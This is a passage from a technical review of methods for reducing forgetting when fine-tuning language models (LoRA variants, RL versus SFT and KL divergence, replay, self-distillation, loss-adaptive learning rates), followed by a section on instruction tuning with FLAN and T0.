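Researchers have proposed many changes to LoRA, but the plain version still does well at limiting forgetting. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compares it with five other adapter methods in 12 settings, most of them in mathematics or coding. Plain LoRA forgot the least in nine of the settings. In one of the other three, which used a Qwen model and a small adapter, it forgot the most because the experiment's selection procedure had picked an unusually high learning rate.

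One approach protects the adapter weights that matter most to old abilities. Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, call their version LaLoRA. Before fine-tuning, they compute the gradient of the loss on a small sample of general data and square it for each adapter weight. A large square means that changing the weight would quickly alter the model's predictions on that data. They then add a penalty to the training loss:

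penalty = λ Σᵢ Fᵢ (φᵢ − φᵢ⁰)²

Here φᵢ is an adapter weight, φᵢ⁰ is its starting value, Fᵢ is its importance and λ sets the overall strength. The important weights stay near their starting values, where the adapter has no effect, and the rest are free to change.

Sliwa and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on GSM8K with rank-16 adapters and measured other abilities with the same three tests that Biderman and colleagues used. For comparison, they tried a penalty that treats all weights as equally important and two earlier methods, MIGU and MiLoRA. MIGU updates only the weights in the parts of a layer with the largest outputs, and MiLoRA starts the adapter from the weakest directions of the original matrix.

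| Method | Other abilities (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 60.9 | 24.8 |
| LaLoRA, set to favour retention | 64.9 | 24.0 |
| LaLoRA, set to favour learning | 63.5 | 25.3 |
| Equal penalty, set to favour retention | 65.7 | 18.4 |
| Equal penalty, set to favour learning | 63.3 | 24.8 |
| MIGU, set to favour retention | 63.8 | 25.3 |
| MiLoRA | 62.3 | 24.2 |

LaLoRA retained 4 points more than plain LoRA on the other abilities and lost only 0.8 points on the target task, which is within the variation between runs. Its lead over the best alternatives is small. MIGU did at least as well on both measures as LaLoRA tuned for learning, and the equal penalty, tuned the same way, came close. The importance weights helped most when the penalty was strong, where the equal penalty lowered the mathematics score by more than 6 points.

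LaLoRA estimated importance using general data from the same three datasets that measured forgetting, which favours it. Estimating importance from only one of them still protected scores on all three, so the benefit isn't limited to the exact data in the estimate. But the three datasets are rather similar, and the experiment doesn't show whether LaLoRA would protect a distant ability such as translation. One batch of examples from each dataset was enough for the estimate. Sliwa and colleagues suggest that developers of open models publish importance estimates with the weights, so that users wouldn't need any general data.

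A second approach limits the strength of each direction in the adapter. Wi and Park (2026), in *Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?*, write the adapter as a singular value decomposition and cap its singular values during training. The cap is a chosen point in the range of the original matrix's singular values, so it adjusts to each matrix. Wi and Park trained Llama 2 7B on eight commonsense tasks and measured forgetting with perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The base model's perplexity on a collection of books was 6.61. After training with plain LoRA, it rose to 11.36, and accuracy on the new tasks was 77.6%. With the cap, perplexity rose only to 8.29, and accuracy was 81.0%.

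The effect was even larger in RoBERTa. Before training, the model predicted hidden words in a collection of books with 61.6% accuracy. After it learned to recognise paraphrases with plain LoRA, its accuracy was 3.8%. With the cap it was 32.0%, still a loss of nearly half the original accuracy. The learning rate and α strongly affect forgetting, so the collapse under plain LoRA may partly reflect its settings. A lower learning rate might have prevented some of the damage without a new method.

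Other designs restrict where the adapter can act. *OPLoRA* (2025) removes any part of the adapter's change that lies along the strongest directions of the original matrix, which guarantees that those directions and their strengths stay the same. New directions can still grow to any strength, so intruders remain possible. *Put the Space of LoRA Initialization to the Extreme* (2025) takes the inputs each layer receives when the model processes general text and builds the adapter's first matrix, A, from directions those inputs hardly use. For a familiar input x, Ax is then close to zero, so the adapter's contribution BAx is too.

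Quercia and colleagues tested which part of the original matrix an adapter should start from. They split the matrix into directions with SVD, move a group of them into the adapter for training and freeze the rest. PiSSA, an earlier method, moves the strongest directions and MiLoRA moves the weakest, but both lowered accuracy on the original task more than moving a group from the middle. After training on the 11 sets of photographs, that accuracy fell by 6.5 points with PiSSA and by 2.6 points with a group starting a third of the way down from the strongest direction. Using the middle group also gave slightly higher accuracy on the new photographs.

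Results on Llama 2 7B were more mixed. With mathematics as the target task, a group starting three quarters of the way down reached 43.0% accuracy, against 39.5% for PiSSA and 40.2% for MiLoRA, each with its own recommended settings. Its forgetting score, which measures how far the model's predictions have moved from the base model's, was 3.61, between PiSSA's 3.26 and MiLoRA's 4.27. The middle groups also worked at a higher learning rate. At that rate, some PiSSA and MiLoRA runs became unstable, and the two methods' average accuracy on mathematics fell to 21% and 32%, respectively.

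## How can the weights be trained with less forgetting?

Most of the adapter designs limit forgetting by restricting how the weights can change. A developer can also let every weight change and instead choose which answers the model learns from, what older data to mix in with them, or how large each training step is. Several recent studies judge these choices by how much the model's output probabilities change during training.

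### KL divergence

The usual measure of that distance is KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. If the base model gives an answer y the probability p(y) and the fine-tuned model gives it q(y), then

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) ln(p(y)/q(y))

where the sum runs over all possible answers. The result is zero if the two models agree exactly. It grows when the fine-tuned model gives a low probability to answers that the base model often gave.

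Suppose a base model answers "What is 2 + 2?" with "4" half of the time, "four" 30% of the time and "5" the rest of the time. Two fine-tuned versions of it are each right 99% of the time:

| Answer | Base model | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "4" | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.01 |
| "four" | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.98 |
| "5" | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| KL from the base model | 0 | 0.43 | 2.20 |

For version A, the sum is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.62) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.37) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.01) = −0.108 − 0.063 + 0.599 = 0.43. Version A has dropped the wrong answer and kept the old balance between the right ones. Version B has dropped the wrong answer and also switched to one phrasing, a change that KL detects but an accuracy test wouldn't.

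The KL divergence depends on the order of the two models. The forward KL, KL(p‖q), puts the base model first. The reverse KL, KL(q‖p), is 0.18 for version A and 1.09 for version B.

### Reinforcement learning against supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning can easily produce something like version B, because the example answers come from elsewhere and may be phrased in ways the model rarely uses. In RL, the model trains on its own answers. With GRPO, a common RL algorithm, the model writes a group of answers to each question and a program scores them. Training then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

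Shenfeld and colleagues compared RL and SFT on a 3-billion-weight Qwen 2.5 model that had already had instruction tuning. Both methods used the same questions to train it on new tasks in mathematics, chemistry and tool use. RL gave a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For SFT, the team used worked answers from stronger models (DeepSeek R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry) and kept only those that reached the right result. Six benchmarks measured the model's old abilities, including common sense, general knowledge, instruction following and programming.

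As accuracy on the new task rose, scores on old tasks stayed almost level with RL but fell with SFT. The contrast was sharpest in mathematics, where even a small gain from SFT came with a large loss on old tasks. In chemistry and tool use, SFT did limited damage at first and much more as it approached its highest accuracy. When the team repeated the SFT runs on chemistry with models of 7 and 14 billion weights, the larger models started with better general scores but still lost old abilities as they gained new ones.

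Chen, Razin and colleagues (*Retaining by Doing*, 2026) ran a similar comparison on larger models and reported the size of the losses. They trained each model on one of three tasks: following instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU), or Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The drop is the average loss in performance on the tasks the model did not train on, which also included harder mathematics and two safety tests. A negative drop is an improvement.

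| Model and target task | Gain with SFT | Drop with SFT | Gain with GRPO | Drop with GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

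RL caused almost no forgetting in five of the six cases and usually improved performance on the trained task at least as much as SFT did. The exception was instruction following, where SFT gained about 7 points more than RL in both models. For Qwen, that extra gain might be worth a 5.6-point drop elsewhere.

Chen and colleagues also tested how often the models' replies in ordinary conversation beat GPT-4's. Llama won 41.6% of the time before training, 42.0% after RL on Countdown and 0.0% after SFT on the same task. The SFT result suggests format specialisation, with the model answering ordinary requests as if they were number puzzles.

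RL has two practical drawbacks. The model has to write new answers at every training step, which takes far more computation than reading supplied ones, and a program has to be able to score the new answers. So RL suits an accounting question with one correct figure much better than a request for a tactful letter to a client.

### Predicting forgetting from the new task alone

Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for one quantity that would predict forgetting under both methods. The best predictor they found was the forward KL, averaged over inputs from the new task. A developer can calculate it during training without testing the model's old abilities.

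Most of the evidence comes from a toy problem. The team trained a small network to recognise items of clothing and to label handwritten digits as even or odd. The network labels a digit by naming any digit of the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct for a picture of a 4. The team then fine-tuned the network on the digits alone and measured how well it still recognised clothing. For SFT, they chose labels arbitrarily, such as 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one. For RL, they rewarded any digit of the right parity.

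They made about 500 measurements per method, varying the learning rate and the length of training. When they plotted forgetting against KL, the SFT and RL results fell on the same curve. A quadratic fit to KL accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). Measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for 34% to 58%, and changes in the network's internal activations for 52% to 55%. In the language models, the same kind of fit to KL accounted for 71%.

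If forgetting depends on KL, SFT should forget little when its labels keep the model close to where it started. The digit task is simple enough to test this. For each picture, the team took the original network's probabilities, removed the digits of the wrong parity and rescaled the rest. In the example above, this would give "4" a probability of 0.625 and "four" 0.375, close to version A. SFT on labels drawn from these "oracle" distributions forgot less than RL did. In another test, SFT on answers from an RL-trained model matched RL's trade-off between learning and forgetting. Both results suggest that the choice of training answers matters more than the algorithm.

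The shift extends beyond the new task. Shenfeld and colleagues compared how models internally represented random Wikipedia paragraphs before and after training. A score of 1 means that the pattern of similarities between paragraphs stayed the same. An RL model scored 0.94, while an SFT model with similar accuracy on the new task scored 0.56. The team doesn't know why a larger shift on the new task does more harm to old ones.

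### Why a model's own answers keep it close

The two losses differ mainly in where the answers come from. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the model gives answer y to question x. SFT minimises −ln π(y|x) for a supplied y. RL minimises −A ln π(y|x) for a y that the model has just produced, where the advantage A is positive if the answer is better than usual and negative if it is worse. SFT can push the model towards an answer it almost never gives, but RL hardly ever does, because it can only reward answers the model has produced.

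Suppose the base model is asked "What is 2 + 2?" 1,000 times and answers "4" about 500 times, "four" 300 times and "5" 200 times. Keeping only the right answers gives 62.5% "4" and 37.5% "four". Shenfeld and colleagues prove that this filtered distribution has the smallest reverse KL from the base model of all distributions that are always right, in this case ln(1/0.8) ≈ 0.22. They also prove that RL with a reward of 0 or 1 converges to the always-right model closest to its starting point, under conditions that real neural networks don't fully satisfy.

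RL also differs from SFT in penalising wrong answers, so the team tested whether that was the source of its advantage. On the chemistry task, an RL method that only rewards right answers behaved like GRPO, while a method that learns from supplied pairs of right and wrong answers behaved like SFT, so the important factor was training on the model's own answers. Chen and colleagues ruled out another explanation, the penalty on KL divergence from the starting model that GRPO often includes. Removing it made little difference except in the Llama models trained on instruction following.

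The samples also have to be recent. Shenfeld and colleagues' proof implies that the safest data for SFT should be right answers sampled from the base model. Chen and colleagues tried this with up to five answers per question and still found severe forgetting. In a 1-billion-weight Llama model trained on instruction following, the forward KL reached 52.4, compared with 2.6 under GRPO. The model had therefore moved well away from the distribution that produced its training data. One possible reason is that a few fixed answers per question represent that distribution poorly, and repeated training on them makes those texts too likely.

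Chen and colleagues had the current model write new answers before each pass through the data. SFT on these answers matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary SFT, with little or no forgetting. The method still requires a way to check answers, but the model can write them in bulk instead of at every step.

Training on a model's own samples doesn't always prevent forgetting. Chen and colleagues simulated training with bell curves, one for the old behaviour and one for the new. When the model started with a single curve over the old behaviour, RL forgot slightly more than SFT, losing 0.70 of its overlap with the old curve compared with 0.64 for SFT. When the model had a second curve it could move, RL kept the old one almost intact, while SFT lost 0.12 of the overlap. But RL also began to forget as the new target moved further from the model's starting point.

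### Does KL predict forgetting elsewhere?

Chen and colleagues also tested the proposed law on two small models, using three tasks and three training methods. The correlation between KL and forgetting was 0.52, so KL accounted for about 27% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 71% in Shenfeld and colleagues' language models.

Part of the gap comes from combining different tasks. The KL values for SFT were 847 and 1,255 on Countdown but between 9 and 61 on the other two tasks, so no single line fits all three tasks. When the correlation is calculated separately for each task from the same published figures, it is 0.75 for instruction following and 0.90 for both MMLU and Countdown. But each correlation uses only six runs and mostly reflects the large gap between RL and the two kinds of SFT. KL was less reliable at ranking the SFT runs. On MMLU, the Llama model trained on its own samples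 had a lower KL than the one trained on another model's answers (39.3 against 48.4) but forgot more (34.6 points against 28.9).

Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, found a weaker relationship when models learned from documents. Their data were 5,000 invented news-style passages, called KUP, and a set of 3,226 biomedical documents, called BioASQ. They calculated the correlation between KL per token and the loss on two old abilities:

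| Model | Training data | Instruction following | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | News-style passages | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Biomedical documents | −0.54 | 0.39 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | News-style passages | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Biomedical documents | −0.55 | −0.40 |

On the biomedical documents, a larger shift in output often went with less forgetting, the opposite of the prediction. Each correlation comes from only six fine-tuned models, as the team points out. With so few points, a correlation must be beyond about ±0.81 to be significant at the 5% level, and none of these reaches that threshold. The biomedical training also generally caused less forgetting, so there was less variation for KL to explain.

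These results limit how a developer can use Shenfeld and colleagues' law, though they don't refute it. A large gap in KL between two methods on the same task is a reasonable warning sign, but a small gap is weak evidence of which model has forgotten more. KL values from different tasks aren't comparable.

### Two behaviours in one model

In *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) study why training on new data alone pushes out old behaviour, using about the simplest setting possible. A model has an old behaviour and a new one, and already performs both perfectly. Training changes only β, the share of its output that is the old behaviour.

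If the two behaviours never produce the same output, the model gives each new example (1 − β) times the probability that the new behaviour alone would give it. The loss on new data, apart from a constant, is therefore

L(β) = −ln(1 − β)

The loss is 1.61 when the old behaviour's share, β, is 0.8, 0.69 when β is 0.5, and 0 when β is 0. Lowering β always lowers the loss, so training drives β towards zero. The model still has a perfect version of the old behaviour but no longer uses it. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan prove the same for any two different behaviours, even if their outputs overlap.

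Replay changes the result. Suppose a share λ of the training examples shows the old behaviour. The loss becomes

L(β) = −λ ln β − (1 − λ) ln(1 − β)

The slope of the loss is −λ/β + (1 − λ)/(1 − β), where λ is the share of replay in the training data and β is the model's share of old behaviour. The slope is zero when β = λ. With 20% replay, the loss is 0.64 at β = 0.05, 0.50 at β = 0.2 and 0.69 at β = 0.5, so the model settles at 20% old behaviour, the same share as in the data.

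Real models can do better than this because their input usually shows which behaviour is appropriate, as it did for Wang and colleagues' mT5 model after training on two tasks. The calculation applies best when the input doesn't make the appropriate behaviour clear.

The same analysis favours RL, but partly by assumption. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan represent RL as minimising the reverse KL to a target that already contains the desired share of old behaviour, while SFT in their comparison is trained only on new data. It's unsurprising that the RL model keeps that share. Their more informative result is that reverse KL barely changes the old behaviour itself if the old and new behaviours are far enough apart.

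They also show how RL could fail in practice. If the old behaviour has fallen to 1% of the model's output, a batch of 64 samples contains none of it 53% of the time, and that step trains only on the new behaviour. Drawing 10% of the samples from old data reduces the chance of such a batch to about 0.06%. The training program can reweight the samples so that the objective stays the same on average.

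### Replay in a large model

Developers usually have the weights of the model they want to fine-tune but not its pretraining data, since few companies release that data. They can instead use the unmodified model to generate replay examples, as Marek and colleagues did for their small transformer.

*Jupiter-N Technical Report* (Drayson, 2026) describes replay on a much larger scale. Jupiter-N is Nemotron 3 Super, NVIDIA's open model with 120 billion weights, adapted to the Welsh language, British culture and work in a computer terminal. About 22% of the training examples were replay, which consisted of conversations and reasoning written by the unmodified model and some of the instruction data NVIDIA had used to train it.

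| Test (%) | Nemotron 3 Super | Jupiter-N |
|---|---|---|
| Welsh school science | 54.0 | 72.0 |
| Welsh general knowledge | 56.0 | 61.25 |
| Terminal tasks | 43.6 | 52.7 |
| Instruction following (IFEval, with reasoning) | 90.2 | 90.2 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 93.56 | 94.01 |

Jupiter-N improved at the target tasks and kept its scores on the two general tests. The Welsh science test has 50 questions, so the gain there is only 9 more correct answers.

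The results don't show how much of this is due to replay, because there was no version of the large model trained without it. The training was also a single pass with a rank-16 LoRA at a low learning rate, which would probably have limited forgetting anyway. Drayson did test training without replay on a related model with 4 billion weights. Its instruction-following score fell from 88.7 to 86.1 without replay and to 88.2 with model-written replay. But its mathematics score fell from 85.8 to 81.7 without replay and to 81.1 with it, so replay didn't help there. Other settings also changed between those runs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of replay.

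Replay is simple and works with any training method, but the developer must pay to write or collect the examples and to train on them, and must guess which abilities need protection.

### The model as its own teacher

RL needs a way to score answers, and replay doesn't provide a way to learn the new task. Distillation, in which one model (the student) learns to match the output probabilities of another (the teacher), can address both problems. The teacher can be a copy of the student that has the right answer or a useful document in its input. The aim is to build the benefit of this extra input into the student's weights while keeping the rest of its behaviour.

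In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer and the teacher computes next-token probabilities at each position in it. Training reduces the KL divergence between the student's and teacher's probabilities. SDFT, which Shenfeld et al. introduced in 2026, uses the model itself as the teacher and gives it a demonstration of the task. In Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan's two-behaviour model, SDFT keeps the old behaviour as long as the demonstration has some influence on the teacher.

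*RAFT* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) combines on-policy distillation with ordinary SFT. The model rewrites each training answer in its own style. If the rewrite stays close enough in meaning, another model merges it with the original. During training, the student learns from these merged answers and also writes its own. A frozen copy of the starting model, with the merged answer in its input, grades the student's answers token by token. The program rebalances the two losses to keep them equally important.

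The team tested this on three models with roughly 3 to 4 billion weights and five subject areas, with about 2,000 questions in each. Average accuracy on the new subjects was 23.2% higher than with SFT, scores on a test of general questions were 18.2% higher, and instruction following scores were 10.2% higher. These are relative increases, not percentage points, and the last two gains recovered only part of what SFT had lost. MMLU scores barely changed under any method. The method requires a complicated pipeline with several helper models, and the student must write out answers throughout training.

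Padmanabhan and colleagues devised a cheaper method for learning from documents, which have no questions and no answers to score. They call it DiSC (distillation via split contexts):

1. The program picks about five sentences from a document.
2. A frozen copy of the starting model, the teacher, predicts each sentence after reading everything before it.
3. The student predicts the same sentences without the preceding text.
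4. Training reduces the KL between the two sets of predictions.

To match the teacher, the student has to store in its weights what the teacher learned from the earlier sentences. Neither model has to generate text, so each document takes one pass through each model.

The table gives results for Qwen 2.5 7B on the invented news-style passages. The last two rows use the learning rate at which the model learned the most while losing no more than about 5 points on any of the three old abilities.

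| Model (%) | New facts | Instruction following | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | – | 57.2 | 27.4 | 56.1 |
| Starting model | 15.5 | 80.7 | 49.9 | 78.7 |
| Full fine-tuning | 40.9 | 65.8 | 24.5 | 69.5 |
| Full fine-tuning with a KL penalty | 40.1 | 69.8 | 27.6 | 75.0 |
| Rank-16 LoRA | 35.6 | 75.9 | 43.5 | 78.7 |
| Full fine-tuning, selected learning rate | 36.3 | 76.7 | 45.2 | 81.7 |
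| DiSC, selected learning rate | 44.2 | 77.7 | 44.3 | 76.2 |

With DiSC, the model learned more new facts than with any version of fine-tuning and kept most of its old abilities. Across the four models and two datasets, DiSC beat full fine-tuning on the new material in six of eight cases, even when fine-tuning used the learning rate that worked best for that material. The biggest improvement over ordinary fine-tuning came from changing only the learning rate, which recovered 21 points in mathematics but lost 4.6 points on the new facts.

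The KL penalty was much less effective. It helped the smaller Qwen model on the same passages, but didn't reliably help with other models and data. A penalty discourages change in general, while the training loss still pushes the model towards the exact wording of the documents.

The table also shows that full fine-tuning undid most of the improvement that the model's developers had made after pretraining, and left mathematics slightly below the pretrained level. Across the seven old abilities, those that had improved more after pretraining tended to lose more in fine-tuning, with a correlation of 0.83 to 0.98 in three models and 0.56 in the fourth, Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B's score on a set of reasoning puzzles had fallen after pretraining, from 56.5 to 47.4, and fine-tuning on the news passages raised it to 53.9. Fine-tuning on plain documents seems to move a model back towards its pretrained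 state, whether that lowers or raises its scores.

### Smaller steps when the loss is high

Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, leave the data and the objective alone and adjust only the learning rate. Their argument has three steps:

1. A training step can change the probability of an old answer only by an amount that depends on how far the weights move, which is the learning rate times the size of the gradient.
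2. The gradient depends on the difference between the probabilities the model gives and those in the training data, and it gets smaller as they come together.
3. That difference is at most proportional to the square root of the loss.

For a learning rate η and a loss L on the current batch, this gives

forgetting in one step ≤ C₁ η √L + C₂ η² L

where C₁ and C₂ are constants. With a fixed learning rate, the limit is highest at the start, when the loss is high. The team's method, FINCH, sets η = κ/√L, where κ is a constant the developer chooses, so the main term stays the same throughout. If κ is 0.00001, the learning rate is 0.000005 at a loss of 4 and 0.00002 at a loss of 0.25. In practice, FINCH uses a running average of the loss and caps the learning rate.

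FINCH takes small steps early in training, which is when the mT5 model learned its answer format, but Prashant and colleagues didn't test whether FINCH prevents format specialisation.

They trained Qwen3-4B and Llama 3 8B on three tasks: facts about 200 invented authors, chemistry questions and instructions in Galician. Four benchmarks measured common sense, knowledge and instruction following. These are the results for Qwen3-4B on the invented authors:

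| Method | Questions about the authors (%) | Average change on the four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.5 | 0 |
| SFT | 83.5 | −9.6 |
| SFT, low fixed learning rate | 65.8 | −1.5 |
| Rank-limited adapter (LoRA) | 82.3 | −7.4 |
| SFT, skipping difficult tokens | 53.8 | +0.6 |
| FINCH | 83.3 | +0.1 |

Skipping tokens to which the model assigns low probability prevented forgetting, but it also prevented learning, because the names and facts the model had to learn are among those tokens. FINCH still trains on them. Summed over two models and three tasks, the average changes were a loss of 61.9 points for SFT and 3.9 for FINCH, a reduction of about 93%. The average loss per model and task was 10.3 points for SFT and 0.7 for FINCH, although gains on some offset losses on others.

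FINCH also protected some forms of reliability. On a test of whether models prefer true answers to popular misconceptions, Qwen3-4B lost 13.9 points after SFT and 2.6 with FINCH. FINCH was less successful at keeping the model's stated confidence in line with its accuracy, as the gap between them grew by 9.1 points, compared with 14.7 after SFT.

The method needs no old data, second model or extra generated text, so it adds little work beyond a search for a good value of κ. The theory assumes a simpler training algorithm than the one in the experiments, and its upper limit on forgetting may be far above the amount that occurs. The comparison may also make FINCH look better than it is. Prashant and colleagues chose each competing method's settings for the highest score on the new task, which tends to select runs with high learning rates. Padmanabhan and colleagues' results suggest that an intermediate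 fixed rate could have forgotten much less while losing a few points of accuracy. The low rate in the table was too low to test this, since it reduced the score on the questions about the authors by 17.7 points.

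## Does training on many instructed tasks help with unseen tasks?

Replay, distillation and smaller training steps can stop a fine-tuned model from getting worse at its old tasks, whereas instruction tuning is meant to make a model better at tasks that its training data leaves out. Developers fine-tune the model on many tasks together, each phrased as a request in ordinary language.

### How developers build an instruction-tuning set

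Researchers built the first large sets of instructed tasks from existing datasets. Wei, Bosma and colleagues rewrote 62 public datasets as instructions for Google's FLAN (Finetuned Language Net), described in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021). They wrote ten templates for each dataset, which are requests with blanks for the data. An entailment template, for example, asks whether a second sentence must be true if the first one is. Up to three templates per dataset reversed the task, for example by asking the model to write a film review with a given sentiment instead of naming the sentiment of a given review. When a task had a fixed set of answers, the input listed them.

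Datasets differ greatly in size, so Wei and colleagues took at most 30,000 examples from each. A long list of tasks can also be less varied than it looks. Natural Instructions, another common source, has about 1,600 tasks of 76 types, but 394 of them are translation tasks (Kadasi, Upperwal and Singh, *ADAPT*, 2025).

Test tasks need to be chosen carefully, because a new set of trivia questions is not really an unseen task for a model that has trained on other trivia sets. Wei and colleagues sorted their datasets into 12 clusters, such as translation and entailment, and counted a task as unseen only if the model had not trained on any dataset in its cluster. Before testing entailment, they also removed paraphrase recognition from the training data, because the two tasks are so similar. They trained a separate model for each cluster they tested. The team acknowledges that the borders between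 clusters are a matter of judgement.

### FLAN and its own base model

Wei and colleagues started from LaMDA-PT, a base model with 137 billion weights. Instruction tuning took 30,000 steps of 8,192 tokens each. This came to about 246 million tokens, roughly 0.01% of the amount used in pretraining.

With the best template for each dataset and no worked examples, FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when GPT-3 had no examples either. It beat GPT-3 with examples on 10. But GPT-3 is a different model, and the scores of FLAN's own base model tell more about what the tuning added. FLAN's scores here are averages over templates, and all the tasks were unseen:

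| Unseen task | Base model, no examples | Base model, with examples | FLAN, no examples | FLAN, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA, %) | 18.4 | 55.1 | 55.0 | 57.2 |
| English–French translation (BLEU) | 11.2 | 31.5 | 32.9 | 33.9 |
| English–Romanian translation (BLEU) | 3.5 | 22.9 | 16.7 | 20.5 |
| Describing data (WebNLG, ROUGE-2) | 6.9 | 46.0 | 29.8 | 48.0 |
| Entailment (ANLI, first round, %) | 39.6 | 39.0 | 47.7 | 44.2 |

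On trivia, FLAN without examples scored the same as the frozen base model with ten examples in its input. The base model could already produce the answers, and tuning replaced the examples. Results on French were similar, but on Romanian and data descriptions the base model with examples was well ahead of FLAN without them. On entailment, examples did not help the base model, which stayed close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. FLAN gained 8 points there, so training on other tasks had evidently taught it something that a few examples could not.

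FLAN gained little on tasks that already look like ordinary text prediction. It beat the base model on only three of seven commonsense and pronoun tasks, most of them posed as unfinished sentences. Wei and colleagues reason that an instruction is redundant when the task is just to continue the text.

### T0 and the larger Flan mixture

Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, got similar results from a much smaller model. They made T0 by taking the 11-billion-weight T5 whose pretraining Lester and colleagues had extended and training it on 39 datasets. They put out an open call to researchers for templates and encouraged variety. Thirty-six people contributed to a collection of 2,073 templates for 177 datasets. One template for spotting paraphrases is written as if by a website administrator who wants to merge duplicate questions.

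T0 was trained on many instructed tasks, but its training left out four kinds of task: entailment, working out what a pronoun refers to, choosing the right ending for a text, and telling apart the senses of a word. With no examples in the prompt for either model, T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of the 11 held-out datasets, although GPT-3 is about 16 times larger.

T0 may also have depended less than GPT-3 on the exact wording of the prompt. Sanh and colleagues tried ten templates on GPT-3 for the entailment task RTE. One scored 58.8%, and the other nine had a median of 53%, barely better than chance. But the prompt still affected T0. Its score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing endings, rose from 33.65% to 57.93% when they removed the instruction and let the model just continue the text.

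Levine and colleagues' frozen J1-Large later equalled T0++, a version of T0 trained on 55 datasets. Google built a larger training mixture for Flan-T5 and Flan-PaLM by combining the public collections and adding new templates. *The Flan Collection* (2023) reports that models trained on this mixture outperformed those trained on the original FLAN data or an extended T0 collection on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, both held out of training, often by large margins.

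### What the gain depends on

Wei and colleagues tested the effect of more varied training tasks by holding out entailment, commonsense and questions answered from memory, then training on between one and seven other task clusters. Each added cluster except sentiment analysis raised the average score on the held-out tasks, and the score was still rising at seven. When Sanh and colleagues increased the number of training datasets from 39 to 49 to 55, the median score also rose at each step on all five held-out datasets they compared.

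The instructions themselves also mattered. Wei and colleagues trained one model on only inputs and outputs, and another with only the name of the task and dataset before each input. Both did much worse than FLAN on unseen tasks. The comparison with the first model is slightly unfair, because it was tested with instructions but trained without them. The comparison with the second is fairer, because the team also tested that model with names in place of instructions, and it still did much worse than FLAN.

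Using more templates per dataset helped T0 but made hardly any difference to FLAN. Going from one to an average of 5.7 raised T0's median score on 8 of the 11 held-out datasets and reduced the variation between wordings on 7. Sanh and colleagues suspect the results differed because their templates were more varied than FLAN's.

Wei and colleagues repeated the experiment with models of 422 million to 137 billion weights. Instruction tuning improved performance on unseen tasks in the two largest models, with 68 and 137 billion weights, but worsened it in models with 8 billion or fewer. The researchers suggest that learning roughly 40 tasks used up the small models' capacity. By Thinking Machines' estimates, however, memorising the 246 million tokens used for tuning would take at most about 250 million bits, and 8 billion weights could hold 16 billion bits, so the explanation works only if pretraining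 had already filled most of that capacity.

Sanh and colleagues, by contrast, found that instruction tuning helped even a small model, a T5 with 3 billion weights. They point to T5's gap-filling pretraining and the variety of their templates as possible explanations. Neither team ran an experiment that would decide between the two.

### What does the model learn?

Instruction tuning may teach a general skill of following instructions. The drop in FLAN's scores without instructions supports this. Sanh and colleagues decline to draw that conclusion about T0, because other researchers had found that models can do well with prompts whose wording makes little sense.

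Another possibility is that the model learns the formats and steps of particular tasks, and improves on a new task only as far as it resembles them. For example, training on many multiple-choice questions gives a model practice at picking an option, which helps with any new multiple-choice test. Training on just two tasks was enough to keep mT5 answering trivia questions, so even a little variety in format makes a difference.

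The model may also learn very little from instruction tuning, which would only make it easier to draw out abilities the base model already had. The trivia and translation scores in the table fit this explanation well, as do the results in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025), which compares base and instruction-tuned versions of models on 94 tasks about real-world statistics. The tuned version did as well or better in every model family, though all the scores were poor. On some tasks, tuning raised a score of exactly zero, perhaps by correcting the format of the answers.

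### A frozen base model with three examples

If tuning mostly draws out what the base model can already do, a good prompt should do nearly as well. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) first examined how much tuning had changed the model. They had the chat version of Llama 2 7B answer 1,000 requests, then checked how the base model ranked each token of each answer, given the request and the answer so far.

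The chat model's token was also the base model's top-ranked token 77.7% of the time, and among its top three 92.2% of the time. In three pairs of 7-billion-weight models, only 5% to 7% of tokens fell outside the top three. These tokens were mostly stylistic, such as "However", "Thank" and the openings of apologies, and were most common near the start of an answer.

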